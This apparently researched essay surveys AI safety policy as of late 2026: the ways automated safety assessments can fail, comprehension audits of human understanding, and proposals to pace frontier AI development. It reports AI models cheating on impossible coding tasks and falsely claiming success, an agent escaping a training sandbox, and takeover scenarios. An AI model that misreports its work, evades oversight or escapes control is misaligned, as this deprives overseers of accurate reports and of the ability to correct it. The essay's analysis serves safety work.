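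An assessment can fail even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that N+1 is not scheming, but that all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To put numbers on this, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them bring the chance down to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, after all ten papers, there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers are worthless and the chance of scheming remains 50%. The overall probability is

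$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.10$$

This is about a hundred times higher, and ten more papers using the same theory would barely lower it. The effort-adjusted argument is based on hours of analysis, but hours spent repeating the same assumption add very little.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
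- Some errors will be unlike any that people make. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to be wrong together.
- The volume of research puts reviewers under pressure and hides connections between studies.
- Some arguments may eventually be too difficult for any person to follow.

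Current models already misreport their work when a task is hard enough. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of the 1,601 methods their agents produced, mostly attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same method. But these agents had achievable tasks and knew that a monitor would review their code. The low rate is encouraging for research on well-defined faults, but much less so for the open-ended questions that a safety assessment depends on.

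In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument seems too strong for today's models, whose failures have mostly been survivable and have led to corrections. It becomes more convincing as models grow more capable, which is also when people would be leaving more of the judgement to AI.

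They see two possible solutions. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard question into parts that people can judge, sometimes by having two AI systems debate it. Some parts still require difficult judgement, and existing methods have no good way to recombine answers that share hidden assumptions.

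Researchers can test both approaches on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the early records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the researchers'. They also suggest having non-experts use an oversight method on problems that experts can already judge. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on a model more capable than all of its supervisors.

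### Auditing human understanding

If AI can't yet take over the judgement, people need to understand the research well enough to provide it themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes signs that people are losing this understanding. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work driven by models.

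They also analysed code contributions to AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate where there was evidence of AI use and to 46% elsewhere. Reviewers therefore probably write about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but for almost three times as much code. Comments are only a rough proxy for attention, and open-source projects differ from AI companies. The comment rate also fell where no AI use was detected, which suggests either that AI isn't the only cause or that much of its use goes undetected.

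They think metrics like those of Chan and colleagues do not specify when automation has gone too far. They propose a comprehension audit, similar to the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice. The contributors can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one of them has to give an adequate explanation. The audit requires deep understanding of the design, code and process, and good familiarity with the results.

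The outcome is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has made up the deficit. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The results must not affect anyone's performance review, so that people will admit what they don't know.

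Auditors need to examine only a sample. If a fraction $p$ of all work would fail an audit, the chance that $n$ random audits catch at least one failure is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance, whereas a rate of 5% requires 90. These numbers don't depend on how much work the company produces, so auditors can keep up with a growing volume of code better than people who review every line. But if research became ten times faster, auditors would need to do the 17 audits every nine days instead of every quarter to cover the same amount of progress.

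No company has tried comprehension audits, and few independent auditors have the necessary expertise. The proposal also doesn't require contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do so reliably. Even with better auditing, a team could therefore understand every line of its training code, pass every audit and still produce a model that deceives its supervisors.

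## Slowing development when oversight falls behind

If developers can't shorten the oversight cycle enough, they can still reduce growth per cycle by pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. For a cycle of $L$ days and a tolerable step of $G$, the doubling time must be at least

$$D = \frac{L}{\log_2 G}$$

With a 113-day cycle and a tolerable step of 2, capability can double every 113 days, which is very close to METR's latest estimate of the pace. With a tolerable step of 1.5, a doubling must take at least 193 days, which is close to the average doubling time for time horizons since 2019. So two people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether to slow down if they differ on how far safety evidence carries over from one model to the next.

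The main proposals differ in what they limit.

| Design | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait | How soon a new model can help with AI research | How much better each model is than the last |
| Cap on the rate | Growth in capability, or in the computation spent on research | Whether the chosen measure tracks the dangerous skills |
| Safety requirement | Progress without adequate evidence | How strict the judges are |
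| Halt | All work on more capable models | What happens when the halt ends |

### From the open letter to a proposed wait

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and policy tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI R&D. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the tools ready for later use and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

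They had a reason to turn to government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a general slowdown but any company that slows down alone hands the lead to its rivals. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the US policy think tank IFP, assesses the letter's argument and finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI R&D, but much less understanding of how far this will accelerate capabilities or how dangerous it will be. It still recommends some preparation, partly because an unprepared government might respond to a backlash with poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

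In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down immediately, citing the recent acceleration and the Hugging Face attack. He argued that a swarm of more capable agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

In Amodei's view, a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models have the abilities and faults that researchers need to study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

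His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess its training as well as its finished models. Banks already work with embedded supervisors in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.
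3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. On 29 September, leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that there were still no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

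On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training runs and releases that pose an unacceptable risk. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

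*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two smaller steps Anthropic has taken. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to make later models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

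Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a different design the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

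### How much time a wait buys

The illustrative oversight cycle used earlier takes 84 days if the first correction works, which fits within a 90-day wait. With a second round of correction it takes 119 days, which doesn't fit. A 60-day wait ends before developers finish the first round, and a 14-day wait covers only elicitation. METR's 113-day review was longer than all three waits. So 90 days is roughly enough when things go well, but if testers find a serious fault on day 80, they need the agency to extend the wait.

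During the wait, the company can continue its research with the models it already uses. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest. Their estimates use a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland of that group reaches similar figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI R&D by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

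A variant of the earlier growth model shows what happens when each model is a larger step than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, but the company may use only software that is at least $W$ days old:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,A(t-W)^{\lambda}$$

$A(t)$ is the newest software and $A(t-W)$ is the software allowed to do research. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.3, $\gamma$ is 1.3, as in the earlier example. Without a wait, the first doubling again takes 110 days. The second column of results adds a 90-day wait from day 0, so the company keeps using its starting software for the first 90 days.

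| 90-day cycle | Growth in $A$ without a wait | Growth in $A$ with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 37 | 2.3 |
| 7 | The equation breaks down | 2.8 |

The wait helps a great deal in the later cycles. The equation no longer breaks down on day 586, because the research always depends on software from 90 days earlier. But growth per cycle still rises, and with a tolerable step of 2, oversight falls behind in the fifth cycle instead of the third, which gives developers about six more months. After that, the agency would have to keep lengthening the wait. The software reaches 40 times its starting level around day 540 instead of day 392, a delay of about five months, close to Lifland's upper figure.

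A waiting period lengthens the time between generations of models but doesn't directly reduce the gain from each generation, so growth per cycle can keep rising. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, but a control rod reduces growth per cycle by absorbing neutrons so that each one leads to fewer new ones.

The calculation also assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, as it does in Lifland's version. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless the agency adds them up.

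### Pacing by safety case

A fixed wait ends on schedule whatever the testers have found. Safety-case-based pacing avoids this by requiring a company to argue convincingly, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026) makes two main objections to this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

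An AI company with poor security can create danger even if it never deploys anything unsafe, because thieves could steal its algorithms or an unreleased model and use them. Westover adds that a promise to stop later is hard for others to believe, whereas a company that accepts the losses from slowing down now shows that it is serious. A late, sudden pause might also leave too little time to negotiate an international agreement. And if auditors act on bad behaviour they observe, companies have a reason to avoid releasing models or running risky tests, which would leave people less aware of what the models can do.

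The other objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Regulators might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, or hold development back so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

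The first objection is weaker against OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue, because that rule applies before deployment. The second objection is harder to answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's example, ten sound papers share one false assumption, and an error like that could lead even honest auditors to approve a dangerous model.

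Westover prefers cruder rules as a stopgap. A company might be barred from using any model made in the previous six months, or any made after January 2026, for AI R&D. Or it might have to limit its spending on research computation to between zero and 10% of the level at the end of 2026. Auditors could check such rules without judging whether a model is aligned. In the illustrative cycle, six months would be long enough for three rounds of correction. But people would still have to judge safety when deciding whether to lift the limits.

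### Setting a trigger early enough

Westover compares safety-case-based pacing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Any rule that takes effect at a threshold has this problem, because capability continues to grow while people measure it, decide what to do and bring development to a stop. If those stages take $m$, $d$ and $s$ days, and capability doubles every $D$ days, the trigger has to be no higher than

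$$C_{\text{trigger}} = C_{\text{danger}} \times 2^{-(m+d+s)/D}$$

Suppose measurement takes 60 days, the decision 30 and stopping 20, for a total delay of 110 days. If capability doubles every 110 days, the trigger must be at half the dangerous level. If it doubles every 30 days, the trigger must be at about a thirteenth. If the doubling time shrinks during the delay, the trigger must be even lower. In the earlier example with a $\gamma$ of 1.3, the fifth doubling takes 48 days. A regulator who assumed a constant pace from then on would expect capability to grow 4.9-fold during the delay, but it would grow 6.5-fold.

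Each stage can take longer than planned. METR's review showed that measurement can be the slowest, although Anthropic shortened it by using a forecast to declare its automated R&D threshold met. Governments that need new powers can take years to decide, so they have to create those powers before the trigger fires. This is a good reason for the open letter's modest request.

Stopping can also be less effective than it looks. Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Most of the progress continued because the company's other research did. OpenAI did more in September, when it paused both training and testing of its most capable models, but only after an agent had escaped from a training sandbox. Waiting for an incident before pausing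 works only if people can recover from the first one.

Setting the trigger very early also has drawbacks. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that if developers pause too soon, safety work has less effect and they learn less about where the critical period begins. The post recommends adjustable brakes instead of a single pause, such as caps that rise over time at a rate regulators can change, or taxes that they can raise and lower. A false alarm would then do less harm, so regulators could act on weaker evidence. These brakes also need a working measurement system, because a regulator that measures too slowly will adjust them to suit a model that is already out of date.

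### Objections from politics, competition and lost benefits

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argues that the rules impose fixed costs that a large company with a single family of models can absorb but the makers of many small, customised models can't. In September, he had said that product liability, rather than a system of official approval, should discipline AI companies, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him on the wider alarm: "I think this is becoming a panic."

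The concern about fixed costs is reasonable for audits and risk assessments, which take staff and money whatever the company's size. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, which applies only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities and so mostly slows the leading companies. A regulator could exempt small models from most of the rules, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

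Amodei replies that companies should have to meet safety rules and remain liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but says it isn't enough alone, because companies' incentives don't match the public interest. Courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for the largest disasters Amodei has in mind.

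Competition with China limits how long the United States can slow down alone. Westover puts the US lead at several months, so the four-month delay in Gould and Bostock's estimate could use up much of it. Westover also thinks the lead is larger than it looks because much Chinese progress follows American progress. If so, a US slowdown would also slow China somewhat. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on exports of AI chips while it seeks an agreement with China, and argues that its advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. But this advantage is too small for a slowdown of many years, which Lifland thinks is necessary to make the risk very small.

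Slower progress also harms people by delaying AI's benefits. Amodei, who believes AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. IFP suggests reducing this harm by moving computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to running existing models and building applications for them. People would still have to wait for benefits that only more capable models can provide, but they would get more out of existing ones.

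### Would building sooner keep later progress more gradual?

Some people who accept the continuity premise oppose slowing down because they think it would make later progress more sudden. Altman once argued that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less "compute overhang", or computing power that developers have yet to use for training.

The growth rates used earlier show how large such an overhang could be. Training computation has grown about fourfold a year and effective compute about 11-fold. Suppose a government bans larger training runs for a year while companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, then lifts the ban all at once. The next model could use about 11 times the effective compute of the last, so a year's growth would arrive in one step. If the ban also covered research on algorithms, the step would be about fourfold.

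*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds two more reasons for building sooner. Coordination was easier while only a few companies led the field, all of them Western and most of them aware of the risks. Time during the takeoff is also worth more than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments can respond to something they can see. One commenter guesses that a six-month pause would leave three fewer months later on, because hardware would keep improving even if algorithms didn't. On that guess, a pause is worthwhile only if a month later on is worth less than two months now.

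This was a serious argument against a pause in 2023, and it matches Amodei's view that developers then had little use for the extra time. By late 2026 it had become a weaker reason to put off a pause. Models now do a growing share of AI research, so the valuable period for which developers would be saving time may already have begun. The coordination point is also weaker, since Chinese companies are only months behind.

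Overhang remains a good reason to design the end of a slowdown carefully. A ban that ends overnight lets companies use all their accumulated chips and ideas at once, which creates the jump that the continuity premise rules out. A cap that rises steadily lets them use these gradually. Limiting chip purchases would keep chips from accumulating, but it would also leave less computing power for the models people already use.

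### The case for a halt

Other critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Mowshowitz reports that in November, Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right about the timing, there would be time for at most four 90-day waits before the possible takeover.

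In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing to do is stop the car. Häggström assumes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. The company's current commitment to wait 14 days per generation would then delay that point by 84 days, even if no progress took place during the waits. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees from its rivals, and thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally.

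If one company stopped alone, others might continue. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes starting with a temporary, government-imposed pause for all US companies that would also cover internal models. Officials could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. This would be easier to check than a limit on capability, because inspectors would only need to see what the chips were being used for.

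Lifland would use such a pause to show China that the United States is serious and to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have US companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing the lead. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland doesn't expect anyone to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence that soon, even with AI accelerating the research.
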